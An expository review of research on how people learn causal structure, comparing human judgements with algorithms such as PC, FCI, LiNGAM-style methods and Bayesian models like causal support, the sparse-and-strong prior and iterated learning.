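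Participants who only watched judged 44 percent of the connections correctly after ten observations. Those who received ten explanations instead judged 71 percent correctly, and those who received both kinds of evidence judged 67 percent correctly. The ideal learner gained from having both, but participants with both seem to have ignored their observations of the lights. For 48 of the 53 people in that group, a model that used only the explanations predicted their answers better than one that used both kinds of evidence.

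The 44 percent is probably no better than a person would score by never drawing an arrow. The display began each time with no arrows. There are six types of graph on three lights, from no arrows to an arrow between every pair, and participants worked through six devices. If they saw one device of each type, a person who never drew an arrow would be right on 8 of 18 connections, or 44 percent. Watchers changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of their responses and a wrong answer to a right one in 8.7 percent, so their revisions had almost no net effect on accuracy. The ideal learner improved steadily on some of the same devices. These results suggest that people did not match a Bayesian benchmark from observations, although Ambuehl and colleagues cite the study as an example of people doing so.

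People do better when they can check the data against a definite claim. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) in which participants saw two competing causal models of four variables and could open any of 18 charts of the data. Three fifths of them consistently rejected models that did not fit. They mostly checked whether a predicted correlation was present, much as the PC algorithm does, and rarely looked at its size. Tripling the reward made no difference, so those who failed apparently lacked ability rather than motivation.

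### Learning by intervening

In Lagnado and Sloman's experiments, people who could set the variables themselves chose the right graph more often than those who watched. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, found the same advantage with a story about three aliens who read one another's minds. In their first experiment, participants only observed and had to decide whether two aliens were reading the third's mind or one alien was reading both of the others' minds. Later experiments allowed every arrangement and let participants intervene. Even then, according to Bahr and colleagues' later review of the study, their answers were far from optimal.

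The best human scores come from Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*. Their 105 participants saw a computer chip with three components and two possible wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. They could switch on any component and see which others lit up, as often as they liked, at a cost of ten cents each time from a possible one-dollar bonus. Participants knew that each link worked 80 percent of the time and that nothing lit up by itself. After an average of 1.56 interventions, they chose the correct diagram 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

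How often a learner identifies the right diagram depends on which component they switch on. Suppose one diagram is a chain from A to B to C, and the other is a fork in which A activates both B and C. Switching on B is the best test, because C then lights up 80 percent of the time under the chain and never under the fork. A learner who picks the more probable diagram afterwards will be right 90 percent of the time. Switching on A leads to the right answer only 58 percent of the time, because B and C usually light up under both diagrams. It feels more natural, though, because it can set off every link.

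Coenen and colleagues found that people mixed the two approaches, favouring both tests that separate the diagrams and tests that produce a lot of activity. Over all 27 pairs of diagrams, a simulated learner that always made the most informative choice was right 92 percent of the time after a single intervention. People came fairly close to this with slightly more data. In a second experiment, participants who first worked on problems where the activity-seeking approach did badly shifted towards the informative one. The journal version, *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), added a third experiment, in which time pressure shifted people towards the activity-seeking approach.

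### Telling forwards from backwards

Cause and effect also differ in a way that people might be able to see. Meding, Janzing and colleagues (*Perceiving the arrow of time in autoregressive motion*, 2019) showed volunteers a dot jumping left and right on a screen. Each position was a weighted sum of the previous four plus a random amount. Some sequences ran forwards and others backwards. The volunteers sorted them into two categories, which a cover story called harmless and dangerous bacteria, without knowing that one category was the other in reverse.

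The clue is the one that LiNGAM uses, so it disappears if the pushes follow a normal distribution. A single exponent controlled the shape of the distribution. At 1 it was normal. Below 1 it had two peaks, so most pushes were moderate in size, in one direction or the other. Above 1, most pushes were tiny and a few were very large. The researchers measured how close to 1 the exponent could get before accuracy fell to 75 percent.

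The researchers tested four algorithms on the same sequences. The first, ResDep, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2009, fits the equation in both directions and picks the direction in which the leftover errors depend less on the earlier positions. The second was a neural network trained on 30,000 sequences for each kind of noise. The third was an ideal learner that used the exact equation and noise distribution. The fourth was a five-line rule that finds the dot's furthest point from the centre and checks whether the big jump came just before or just after it.

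| | Two-peaked noise (exponent) | Noise with rare large pushes (exponent) | Uniform noise (accuracy) | Positions needed for 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 1.62 | 50% | 17.8 |
| ResDep | 0.64 | 1.48 | 70% | 42.7 |
| Five-line rule | 0.67 | 1.52 | 75% | 18.1 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 1.19 | 96% | 8.1 |
| Ideal learner | 0.87 | 1.18 | 97% | 7.7 |

People were about level with ResDep on two-peaked noise and perhaps slightly worse with rare large pushes. In the test of sequence length, which used only two-peaked noise, they needed far fewer positions than ResDep. This is the strongest result in favour of people in this literature, but ResDep's software has trouble fitting short sequences and performed at roughly chance level at eight positions or fewer, so a better version might close some of the gap. The people were also not typical, because seven of the 17 volunteers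 failed an initial screening test on easy sequences and the length test used four of the best among the remaining ten. The figure of 17.8 therefore describes roughly the top quarter of the volunteers, and even they needed more than twice as many positions as the ideal learner.

People and algorithms can be equally accurate but use different methods. Two independent observers who are each right 80 percent of the time should give the same answer on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of sequences. If they agree more often than that, they probably use similar cues. Meding and colleagues found that people agreed with one another, and with the five-line rule, more than independent observers would. They found no such agreement between people and ResDep, the neural network or the ideal learner. Some resemblance to the rule was expected, because the researchers wrote it after hearing the volunteers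 describe what they did. The result with uniform noise is evidence that the rule does not fully explain people's judgements. Following the rule would have given 75 percent accuracy there, but people performed at chance, and the researchers could not explain why.

Scatter plots give a similar clue without any motion. *Understanding Human Judgments of Causality* (Kazama, Suhara and colleagues, 2019) tested online workers on 60 plots of real pairs of variables from fields such as chemistry, ecology and economics. In each task, workers saw nine solved examples and then judged for twelve plots whether A caused B, B caused A, or neither. A neural network trained on 3,990 other pairs was right on 65 percent of the plots, and the same kind of network trained on only nine examples was right on 45 percent. The majority vote of the best third of the workers, whom the paper calls experts, was right on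 60 percent.

The difference between 60 and 65 percent is three plots, but this is weak evidence that expert people match a well-trained network, because the researchers picked the experts by their scores on these same plots. If all 60 workers on a set of twelve plots had guessed at random, the luckiest 20 would have averaged about 48 percent instead of 33. Their majority vote would have been right on about three plots in four, because the vote pools their lucky answers. The real experts did worse than that, presumably because many workers made the same mistakes. The middle third is a better guide to human ability because the sorting inflates its score much less. Its majority vote was right on 43 percent of the plots, which is a little above chance and no better than the network with nine examples.

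### Breaking glasses

Bahr, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Cause-effect perception in an object place task*, used a task closer to everyday life than abstract diseases or jumping dots. They asked 21 people to move a wine glass between two plates in virtual reality, using a device that let them feel its weight and the force of contact. The glass broke if they put it down too hard. Heavier glasses could take more force. Blue glasses could take more than green ones, and green more than red. Each person moved 240 glasses over three sessions, and after each session drew the links they believed in among weight, colour and breakability. Weight and colour both cause breakability, so the graph is a collider, which can be identified from observation alone.

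The share of people who had found the link with weight rose from 57 percent after the first session to 76 percent by the end, and the share who had found the link with colour rose from 24 to 43 percent. At first 24 percent also drew a link between weight and colour that did not exist, but this fell below 5 percent. Nobody gave a direction for any link, and everyone said they would need more data to do so, although it is hard to imagine how a glass's breakability could change its colour.

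In the preprint *Cause-Effect Perception in an Object Place Task*, Bahr, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) also ran three algorithms on each person's data: PC; FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes; and FGES, a fast version of greedy equivalence search. They reported that all three recovered the true graph fairly reliably and that FGES was the most stable. This isn't a clear win for the algorithms, because their data included the exact force at which each glass would break, which the people never saw.

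For the journal version, the researchers added a test in which the algorithms had only what people could observe: weight, colour, force of contact and whether the glass broke. They report the results of one algorithm, FCI, as typical of all three. FCI now found the link with weight in 81 percent of cases and the link with colour in 19 percent, or 17 and 4 of the 21 participants' records. Of the 21 people, 16 found the link with weight and 9 the link with colour. The earlier advantage had disappeared, since neither difference is large enough to show that people or FCI did better. The questionnaire also helped people by naming the variables that might matter. FCI, which reports a link only when the statistical evidence for it is fairly strong, never drew the false link between weight and colour. People found the weaker link, with colour, more often partly because they were readier to suspect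 links in general.

A questionnaire may also miss some of what people learn. Nearly everyone put heavier glasses down with more force, and this tendency grew over the sessions. But when the researchers asked about their strategy, people described smoother or shorter movements and did not mention the glass's properties.

### What separates success from failure

According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people learn causal graphs better when they can intervene, when they know the order or delay of events, when they have strong expectations about the subject, when the system has little noise, and when each effect has few causes. The studies above support most of this list, though the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

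The claim that intervening helps people has the best support, because Lagnado and Sloman compared people who intervened with people who watched the same kind of system. They also ruled out better information as the reason interveners did better. Their fourth experiment suggested that the advantage came from timing, since someone who acts and then sees a change knows which came first. Ambuehl and colleagues note that children as young as four draw correct conclusions from watching others intervene, at least in simple cases. The high score in Coenen and colleagues' study cannot by itself show how much intervention helps, because participants also had only two diagrams to choose from, knew how strong the links were, and knew that nothing would light up by itself.

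The lights in Nam and colleagues' experiment show why low noise helps. A light with no causes came on half of the time, a light with a cause came on by itself 10 percent of the time, and links worked 90 percent of the time. Suppose only A and B are connected, and B comes on alone. If A causes B, the probability of this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If B causes A, the link must fail and A must not come on by itself, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. The observation hardly favours either direction, and an ideal learner would need more than 5,000 observations on average to be 95 percent sure of the right one. If links never failed, B could not come on alone when B causes A, so one such observation would show that A causes B. If A does cause B, this would happen about once in 20 observations. Part of the problem was therefore impossible for participants to solve from ten noisy observations, although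 the ideal learner still did better than they did.

The two graphs are Markov equivalent if the causal strengths can take any value, but a learner who knows that causes always work can tell them apart from the data. People still failed on White's systems even though these were fully deterministic, probably because they had to keep track of five entities, which allow far more graphs than three do.

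The evidence that familiar content helps people find causes is weaker than it seems. People who broke glasses found the link with weight more often than the link with colour, and everyday experience suggests that heavy glasses are thick and sturdy but that colour makes no difference. But Bahr and colleagues had also given colour a weaker influence than weight. FCI, which had no experience of glasses, also found weight far more often than colour, and by a wider margin than people did. The difference in strength between the two influences could therefore explain the whole pattern. Expectations can also mislead, as when some people assumed that colour and weight must go together.

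When people did well, the researchers had usually told them which causal graphs to consider. Coenen and colleagues showed them two wiring diagrams, and Ambuehl and Thysen showed them two competing models. When people had to come up with the graph themselves, as in the studies by White and by Nam and colleagues, they mostly failed unless somebody explained the events to them. A short list doesn't guarantee success, since Lagnado and Sloman's observers failed with five options. Still, giving people two candidate graphs helps them much as a prior would, because it rules out nearly every other graph in advance. A high score on such a task shows that people can use evidence to choose between hypotheses, but gives little indication of whether they could have found the right hypothesis from the same few cases in daily life.

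### Newer algorithms

Some of these comparisons are old, which matters more for some algorithms than for others. Hashem and Cooper's 1996 algorithm already compared every possible graph, so for three variables no later method can improve on it under the same assumptions. But ResDep and PC make mistakes on small samples that newer methods might avoid. Even if people match PC on 240 broken and unbroken glasses, they may not match the best method of 2026.

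There is no single best algorithm to compare people with. *Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data* (2024) tested 29 algorithms on artificial and real datasets and found that the choice should depend on features of the data. It therefore offers a procedure that recommends an algorithm for a given dataset, with an accuracy above 80 percent. A researcher comparing people with algorithms would first have to choose one that suits the task, because a poor choice would make people look better by comparison.

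The most relevant change is that researchers now train networks on many causal systems in advance, as with FoundCause. The networks in the dot and scatter plot studies were early examples, and both outperformed the people they were compared with. They had trained on thousands of examples of the kind of problem in the test, while people had only a few practice trials and what they had learned elsewhere. FoundCause lost its advantage on real datasets, so these networks may be no better than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar problems.

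*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) tested several language models on a puzzle that 80 people had tried earlier. The puzzle had three solutions, which depended on a hidden causal structure. The people found all three 65 percent of the time, after about 21 attempts on average. They got faster within a puzzle, needing about seven attempts for the first solution and fewer than four for the second. They did equally well whether the structure was a common cause (one cause with two effects) or a common effect (two causes with one effect). By contrast, the models from OpenAI and Google did better with a common cause, and Anthropic's did better with a common effect. Adding pictures made most of the models do worse.

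After their students' poor results, Hashem and Cooper suggested that people might be better at using the meaning of the variables to judge which links are plausible, and that a computer should handle the data. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) tried out the human part of this idea with a standard test network of eight variables and eight links about lung disease. Twenty participants read descriptions of the variables and rated the possible causal relation between each pair, without seeing the network. Some were nearly certain about almost everything, while others were sure of some links and doubtful about the rest. Anyone who wants to give an algorithm such judgements as a prior has to decide how much to trust each person's.

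## The expectation that causes are few and strong

Delta-P and causal power don't account for sample size, and they assume that a causal link exists. But someone who suspects that prawns cause hives first wants to know whether there is a link at all. Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed a measure for that question, *causal support*, which compares two causal graphs. In one, only the background cause produces the effect, and in the other the candidate cause produces it too.

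support = ln [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)]

Neither graph specifies how strong its causes are, so the calculation uses the noisy-OR rule to find the probability of the data at each possible strength, then averages these probabilities with equal weight. For the two evenings with prawns and hives and the two with neither, the average is 0.15 with a link and 0.033 without one. The odds are therefore 4.5 to 1 for a link, and support is ln 4.5, or about 1.5. The earlier calculation with two separate rates gave only 3.3 to 1 because it also allowed prawns to prevent hives. Support of 0 means that the data are equally probable under both graphs, and negative support is evidence against a link.

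### What causal support explains

The table below works out the odds for six imaginary studies of a chemical and a gene.

| Injected mice expressing the gene | Uninjected mice expressing it | Delta-P | Odds from causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 for a link |
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 | 450 to 1 for a link |
| 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.5 | 76 million to 1 for a link |
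| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 5 to 1 against |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 21 to 1 against |
| 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 51 to 1 against |

Evidence against a link builds up slowly because a very weak link is hard to rule out. Griffiths and Tenenbaum put these six studies and three decoys on cards and asked 20 people at MIT to order them by how likely it seemed that the chemical caused the gene to be expressed. Seventeen people ranked the studies with a delta-P of 0.5 higher as the sample grew, and 16 ranked the studies with a delta-P of 0 lower as it grew. If people had ordered the cards at random, about three of the 20 would have produced each pattern. White had found no effect of total sample size in 2003, but people in that study gave ratings, which may have hidden small differences because two studies could get the same number.

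Causal support also explains judgements about chemicals that seem to do nothing. Suppose eight mice get an injection and eight do not. If all 16 express the gene, the odds of a link are close to even, because the chemical had no chance to show an effect, much like the foods in Cheng's scratch test. If none do, the odds are 9 to 1 against a link. Delta-P is 0 in both cases. In a 1997 experiment by Buehner and Cheng, people's ratings at a delta-P of 0 fell as fewer mice expressed the gene. An ideal learner would show the same pattern, though psychologists called it the "frequency illusion".

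People can judge a treatment even without an untreated group for comparison. Griffiths and Tenenbaum imagined a doctor treating a rare illness. The doctor starts with no patients, then sees one recover, then three out of three, then 20 out of 20, and finally reports that all 20 patients on a placebo stayed ill. Delta-P and causal power are undefined without the placebo group. The odds from causal support are 1.5 to 1 after one patient, 2.1 to 1 after three, 3.6 to 1 after 20, and about 13 billion to 1 after the placebo group. Of 20 people, 15 ranked the five stages in this order.

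Causal support's advantage over delta-P is smaller on ordinary tables. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 108 students a set of studies, each with 100 injected and 100 uninjected mice. The students' ratings correlated at 0.952 with causal support and 0.943 with delta-P. However, students rated 70 against 30 lower than both 40 against 0 and 100 against 60, which delta-P does not predict because the difference is 40 mice each time. Causal support predicts the lower rating because chance produces a gap of that size more easily when the rates are near one half. Pearson's chi-square, the standard test for such tables, also predicts it and correlated slightly better with the ratings, at 0.965.

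### Strong causes against large samples

Causal support weights every causal strength equally, as a learner with no expectations about strength would. In *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (2008), Lu, Yuille and colleagues tested whether people do the same by comparing judgements of strong causes in small samples with judgements of weaker causes in large ones. Each of 107 students read one table about an allergy medicine that might cause headaches, decided whether it had any influence, and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale.

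Two of the tables had eight patients with the medicine and eight without. Headaches rose from 0 to 8 patients in one and from 2 to 8 in the other, and causal support gives odds for a link of about 3,000 to 1 and 90 to 1. The other two tables had 64 patients in each group. Headaches rose from 0 to 16 patients in one and from 16 to 48 in the other, which gives odds of about 5,900 to 1 and 4 million to 1. But the students were more confident of a link with the small samples. Their confidence averaged 76.5 for the small samples and 51.3 for the large ones, counting confidence that there was no link as negative. Students who saw headaches rise from 0 to 8 were 85 points sure of a link after 16 patients.

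So people use sample size when strength is equal, as the card sorters did, but a difference in strength easily outweighs it. Lu and colleagues propose that this is because people have a *sparse-and-strong prior*, meaning they expect an effect to have few causes, each of them powerful.

### The formula

For a candidate that may produce the effect, the prior density of a pair of strengths, w0 for the background cause and w1 for the candidate, is proportional to

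e^(−α·w0 − α(1 − w1)) + e^(−α(1 − w0) − α·w1)

The first term is largest when the candidate always works and the background has no effect (w0 = 0, w1 = 1), and the second is largest when the background always works and the candidate has no effect (w0 = 1, w1 = 0). α sets how strong the expectation is. At α = 0 every pair is equally likely, as in causal support. Lu and colleagues set α to 5 after an informal search on an earlier set of data and used that value in all their tests.

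With α = 5, if the candidate cause always produces the effect and the background never does, the density is 1, plus a second term too small to matter. If both causes have strength 0.5, each term is e^(−2.5 − 2.5) = e^(−5) = 0.0067, and the two add up to 0.0135. Before any data, the single strong cause is therefore about 74 times as probable as the two half-strength causes.

We can rewrite the exponents as −α(1 − (w1 − w0)) and −α(1 + (w1 − w0)), so the density depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Two causes that both always work get the same low density as two that never work. Despite its name, the formula mainly expresses the expectation that one cause will be much stronger than the other.

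For a candidate that may *prevent* the effect, Lu and colleagues assume that the background produces the effect strongly, since otherwise there would be nothing to prevent. They also assume that the candidate either always prevents the effect or never does. This version of the prior has no trade-off between the background and the candidate, because they are not competing explanations for why the effect occurs.

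### What the prior does to an estimate

The table compares estimates of how strongly prawns cause hives. The last two columns give an ideal learner's average w1 after seeing the data, first with equal weights and then with the sparse-and-strong prior.

| Hives without prawns | Hives with prawns | Causal power | Equal weights | Sparse-and-strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 evenings | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
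| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The first row shows how the prior speeds up learning. Both learners start with an average estimate of 0.5 for the prawns. If prawns always cause hives, the learner who expects a dominant cause is much closer to the truth after the same four evenings. That learner is also surer that there is a link, with odds of 7.8 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1 (leaving the no-link graph unchanged). The learner needs less data because the prior already gives little weight to most of the combinations of middling strengths that could have produced those four evenings.

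In the second row, hives were common even without prawns, so the learner attributes most of them to the background and lowers the estimate of the prawns' strength. In the third row, the background seems to have no effect, and the learner raises the estimate for the prawns to well above one in four, the proportion of evenings on which they produced hives. The prior tends to lower the estimate for the cause that looks weaker and raise it for the one that looks stronger.

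### How well it fits people's judgements

The evidence for the prior depends on the question people are asked, and it is weak when they judge a cause's strength. Lu and colleagues showed 74 students pictures of DNA strands with and without a protein, then asked them to consider 100 strands with the gene off and estimate in how many the protein would turn it on. A model with the sparse-and-strong prior and one that weighted all strengths equally both correlated with the answers at 0.98, and the equal-weights model had slightly smaller errors. Two models in which the strengths of causes add, as delta-P assumes, reached only 0.77 and 0.76. The good fit therefore came mostly from the noisy-OR rule, which both of the better models used, and the prior added little overall.

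Students rated preventers about six points stronger than producers with matching data. The sparse-and-strong prior predicts this difference when the effect is already common, because a producer competes with background causes to explain the effect and a preventer does not. A model that gives every causal strength equal weight predicts no difference. But the sparse-and-strong prior also predicts that a weak producer will look stronger than the matching preventer when there are no background causes, for the reason in the table's third row, and Lu and colleagues did not reliably find that.

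Lu and colleagues also fitted 114 conditions from 17 experiments by other researchers. Here the model with equal weights did better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.94 and a typical error of 11 points against 15 on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to vague questions and to instructions that did not say whether other causes stayed constant. They may be right, but the evidence for the prior in judgements of strength still comes mainly from their own experiments.

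Two further experiments asked people what they expected before they saw any data. People who heard that a medicine might produce an imaginary condition called malosis guessed that 7.9 of 100 people already had it, compared with 22.4 among those who heard that the medicine might prevent it. The prior predicts this difference, but people could also have answered this way because they know that drug companies seldom look for ways to prevent rare conditions. Lu and colleagues accept this explanation and think it is compatible with theirs.

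The improvement is much larger when the question is whether a link exists. In a headache experiment with 53 students, Lu and colleagues' model correlated with people's confidence at 0.92, against 0.70 for causal support. To get this result, however, they multiplied the prior by a second term, e^(−β(1 − w1)), which favours a strong candidate whatever the background does. They reasoned that people add a cause to a working explanation only if it contributes enough to justify adding it. They chose β = 20, an extreme value, because it fitted these same data best. With that value, the term gives a candidate that works half of the time less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight it gives to one that always works. The term on its own correlated with the judgements at 0.90, so nearly all of the improvement came from the preference for strong causes rather than the preference for few.

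A simpler explanation for part of this is that people asked whether a link exists may partly answer how strong it would be. Models that estimate only strength correlated with the confidence ratings at 0.86, better than causal support did. Someone who confuses the two questions and someone who expects links to be strong will both find eight headaches out of eight more convincing evidence of a link than 16 out of 64.

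Studies of children do not settle the matter either. In 2001 Gopnik and colleagues showed four-year-olds a machine and told them that "blickets" would set it off. When a toy set off the machine three times out of three, 97 percent of the children called it a blicket, and 78 percent did so when it worked two times out of three. Lu and colleagues show that their model produces the same conclusions. But the instructions had also taught the children that only blickets would start the machine. A child who believes that needs to see a toy start the machine by itself only once to conclude that it is a blicket, however strong the child expects causes to be.

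*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) tested such priors in a harder task, where people worked out a causal graph step by step without knowing how reliable the links were or how often events happened by themselves. It compared a prior that weighted all possibilities equally, one that favoured strong links, and one that favoured strong links and little background activity. People changed their graphs less between judgements than an ideal learner with any of these priors would have, so none of the priors could explain how people revised their beliefs.

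### Competition between independent causes

A sharper test of whether people expect causes to be few uses two possible causes that people can observe and that occur independently of each other. Suppose a food causes hives half of the time, and a pollen that is in the air on half of all days, regardless of what people eat, also causes them. A learner who can see both should judge the food by the days without pollen, when it causes hives half of the time however strong the pollen is. If people have a sparse-and-strong prior, they should judge the food to be weaker when the pollen is a strong cause.

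In 2016 Powell and colleagues tested this expectation in three sets of experiments. People rated a moderately strong cause lower when a second, uncorrelated cause was strong than when it was weak, whether the causes produced an effect or prevented one. This effect is called *discounting*. In *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, Rottman lists studies going back to 1993 in which people rated a weak cause lower beside a strong one than beside another weak one, and treats the lower rating as an error.

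People could discount the food without any prior expectation about how many causes there are, if they judged it by delta-P over all days and didn't separate the days with pollen. If the pollen causes hives nine times out of ten, hives occur on 45 percent of days without the food and 72.5 percent of days with it, so delta-P for the food is 0.275. If the pollen causes hives only one time in ten, delta-P for the food is 0.475. The food's causal power is 0.5 in both cases, so the way researchers word the question matters a great deal.

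Alternatively, people may learn both relations correctly and distort them afterwards. Laux, in *Absolute vs. relative assessments in the detection of covariation*, reports experiments with Markman and Goedert in which discounting came from a shift in how readily people reported a relation, and argues that discounting arises when people make the judgement, after learning. A cause might look weak beside a strong one, much as a person of average height looks short beside a basketball player. This effect is hard to separate from a prior, because a learner could also store the counts and apply the prior only when asked. Asking people to predict new cases might distinguish them. If the food only looks weak by comparison, their forecasts for a day with the food and no pollen should still be about right, whereas the prior would lower the forecasts too.

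Ambuehl and colleagues also point out a direct objection, which is that Yeung and Griffiths measured people's priors and found no competition between the candidate cause and the background.

### Why anyone would expect few causes

The oldest reason to expect few, strong causes is simplicity. Lu and colleagues quote Isaac Newton's rule that we should admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain what we see, and cite Tania Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, in which people preferred explanations with fewer causes. Philosophers still disagree about whether simplicity is a guide to truth, so Lu and colleagues base their case on mental economy instead. Each cause a person keeps in mind takes up memory and attention, so it makes sense to keep the ones that are most informative about the effect.

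Suppose each cause is present half of the time, independently of the others, and nothing else produces the effect. Knowing whether a cause that always works is present removes all uncertainty about the effect. Knowing the same about two causes that each work half of the time when present removes about 29 percent of it, and the learner has to keep track of both.

Causes in the world may not actually be few and strong. John Stuart Mill stressed in 1843 that effects can have many causes, while the philosopher David Lewis thought in 1979 that events tend to have few causes and many effects. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) supports the view that causes are few, at least for the interactions that matter to people, and suggests that attending to a few things at a time suits such a world. Lu and colleagues argue that, whatever the world is like, people learn a few strong causes more easily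 than many weak ones, so the causes they know about will mostly be strong, and this experience will reinforce the prior. That could explain why the expectation lasts, but it also means that a lifetime of experience that seems to confirm the expectation is poor evidence that it is true.

### The cost for moderate causes

If people do have this prior, their main error should be to underrate moderate causes that act alongside stronger ones. A patient who takes two medicines, one that usually works and one that works half the time, would tend to undervalue the second and may stop taking it.

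Two things limit the errors this prior causes. First, causes compete only when they occur together. Lu and colleagues point out that learning that poison kills does not make it harder to learn that gunshots do, because the two rarely happen to the same person. Second, the prior matters less as cases accumulate. In the last row of the prawn table, the prior raised the estimate by about 0.15, but with ten times as many evenings in the same proportions, the increase would be only about 0.02. But a patient who has already stopped taking the second medicine will not collect those extra cases.

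## How experiments measure people's priors

Lu and colleagues did not observe people's priors, but judged their formula by how well it predicted people's answers. Other researchers have tried to measure priors more directly. Yeung and Griffiths used a task in which people's answers drift towards the prior, and found no competition between the candidate cause and the background. Others ask people what they expect before showing them any data.

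### Fitting a prior to judgements

Researchers fit a prior by choosing a candidate and a rule for combining causes, working out what an ideal learner with those assumptions would conclude from each contingency table, and comparing these predictions with people's average answers. A close match supports the prior and the rule together, and it can be hard to tell which of them explains the match.

Suppose someone knows that hives come on half of all evenings without prawns. They eat prawns on four evenings, get hives on three, and rate the strength of prawns as a cause at 25 out of 100. If they assume that strengths add, no particular prior is needed to explain the rating, because prawns raised the rate of hives by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Under the noisy-OR rule, the strength that best fits the data is 0.5, but a prior that favours weak causes can lower that estimate. If the prior makes a useless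 cause 2.9 times as probable as a perfect one, with probability falling exponentially in between, the most probable strength after the four evenings is also 0.25.

One small sample cannot distinguish the two explanations, but more data would, because a prior's influence fades as cases accumulate and a rule's does not. If the person gets hives on 30 of the 40 evenings they eat prawns, the noisy-OR learner's estimate rises to 0.48, while the learner who adds strengths still estimates 0.25.

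The choice of tables also matters, because a prior that fits the tables researchers chose may do worse on others. Yeung and Griffiths examined 114 conditions that Perales and Shanks had collected in 2007 from earlier experiments. In 45 percent of them, the effect either always or never occurred in one of the two groups, and in 28 percent the candidate cause made no difference. Perales and Shanks noted that researchers tend to test the kinds of table on which their favoured theory should do well.

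### How the question changes the answer

The person who answered 25 may also have taken the question to ask how many extra evenings of hives the prawns cause. Researchers often leave the meaning of such questions open. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated how strongly a vaccine prevented a disease, from 0 for not at all to 100 for every time. Ratings on such scales often follow causal power, but Ambuehl and colleagues consider it an open question whether people would still use causal power for decisions that depend on delta-P.

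Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, asked 73 adults three questions about the same data on a protein and a gene: how likely it was that the gene's change was due to the protein, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 strands the protein would change. People gave higher and more similar answers about strength than about the 100 strands. They also gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the truth, and these were widest for the 100 strands.

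Shou and Smithson compared the answers with 16 versions of existing causal models. The models fitted answers to the strength question best and the 100-strand question worst, whichever question they were designed for. Each model predicts a single number, so it fits worst where people disagree most. A model can therefore appear better or worse just because a researcher reworded the question.

In one study, a protein raised a gene's activation rate from 25 to 50 percent in one table and from 50 to 75 percent in another, and people's average ratings did not differ between the two. People may have given equal ratings because they use delta-P, which is 0.25 in both tables, rather than causal power, which is 0.33 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Or they may have followed the noisy-OR rule and judged how likely it was that the protein caused a particular activation, which is two in three in both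 tables. We cannot infer the rule from the ratings without knowing which question people had in mind.

A follow-up with 100 people asked two questions in the same tense and answer format. One group judged how likely the protein was to change a new strand. The other read that a strand had changed after exposure and judged how likely it was that the protein was responsible. The second group gave higher answers, as an ideal learner would. In the table people saw, strands changed 25 percent of the time without the protein and 75 percent with it, which gives 0.67 for the first question and 0.89 for the second.

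Another 117 people answered a version that didn't mention that the strand had been near the protein. Their ratings were lower and more varied, and people who thought exposure was likely tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48). A researcher who overlooked this would mistake doubts about the exposure for a belief in weak causes.

### How iterated learning works

Iterated learning does not require the researcher to guess the prior's shape in advance. It began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the speech of the one before. Psychologists later realised that one person could play every generation. In Yeung and Griffiths' version, a participant goes through these steps:

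1. A computer picks starting strengths, such as 0.3 for the background and 0.7 for a protein. Using the noisy-OR rule, it generates random results for 16 DNA strands without the protein and 16 with it.
2. The participant sees the results and estimates how many of 100 strands would have the gene on without the protein. The participant then imagines 100 strands with the gene off and estimates how many the protein would turn on.
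3. The computer divides both answers by 100, treats them as the true strengths, and generates new results, which it presents as coming from a different gene and a different protein.
4. The participant answers again, and the cycle repeats.

Each answer depends on both the data and the prior. The influence of the starting values fades because every round adds random variation to the data, while the same prior shapes every answer. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that the answers converge on the prior if people *sample*, which means giving each answer with a probability equal to their updated belief in it.

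Suppose people think a food must be either a strong cause of hives, producing them 80 percent of the time, or a weak cause, producing them 20 percent of the time. They give "strong" a prior probability of 0.75 and see one case per round. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "strong" rises to 0.92 after a case with hives and falls to 0.43 after a case without. Someone who last answered "strong" will see hives with probability 0.8, so the chance of switching to "weak" is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 0.18. Someone who last answered "weak" switches to "strong" with probability 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.43, or about 0.53.

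If 75 of 100 such people currently answer "strong", about 13 of them switch to "weak" in the next round and about 13 of the other 25 switch to "strong", so the split stays the same. Any other split moves towards this one. If all 100 start with "weak", the expected number answering "strong" is 53 after one round, 68 after two and 73 after three.

The same balance holds for any number of hypotheses. If a hypothesis comes from the prior and the data come from that hypothesis, the pair has probability P(d | h) × P(h). This equals P(h | d) × P(d), so replacing the hypothesis with a fresh draw from the updated belief leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged. Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to sample from distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly. The proof also requires that people can eventually get from any answer to any other. Showing more cases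 per round doesn't change the distribution the answers settle into, but they take longer to reach it because each answer stays closer to the previous one.

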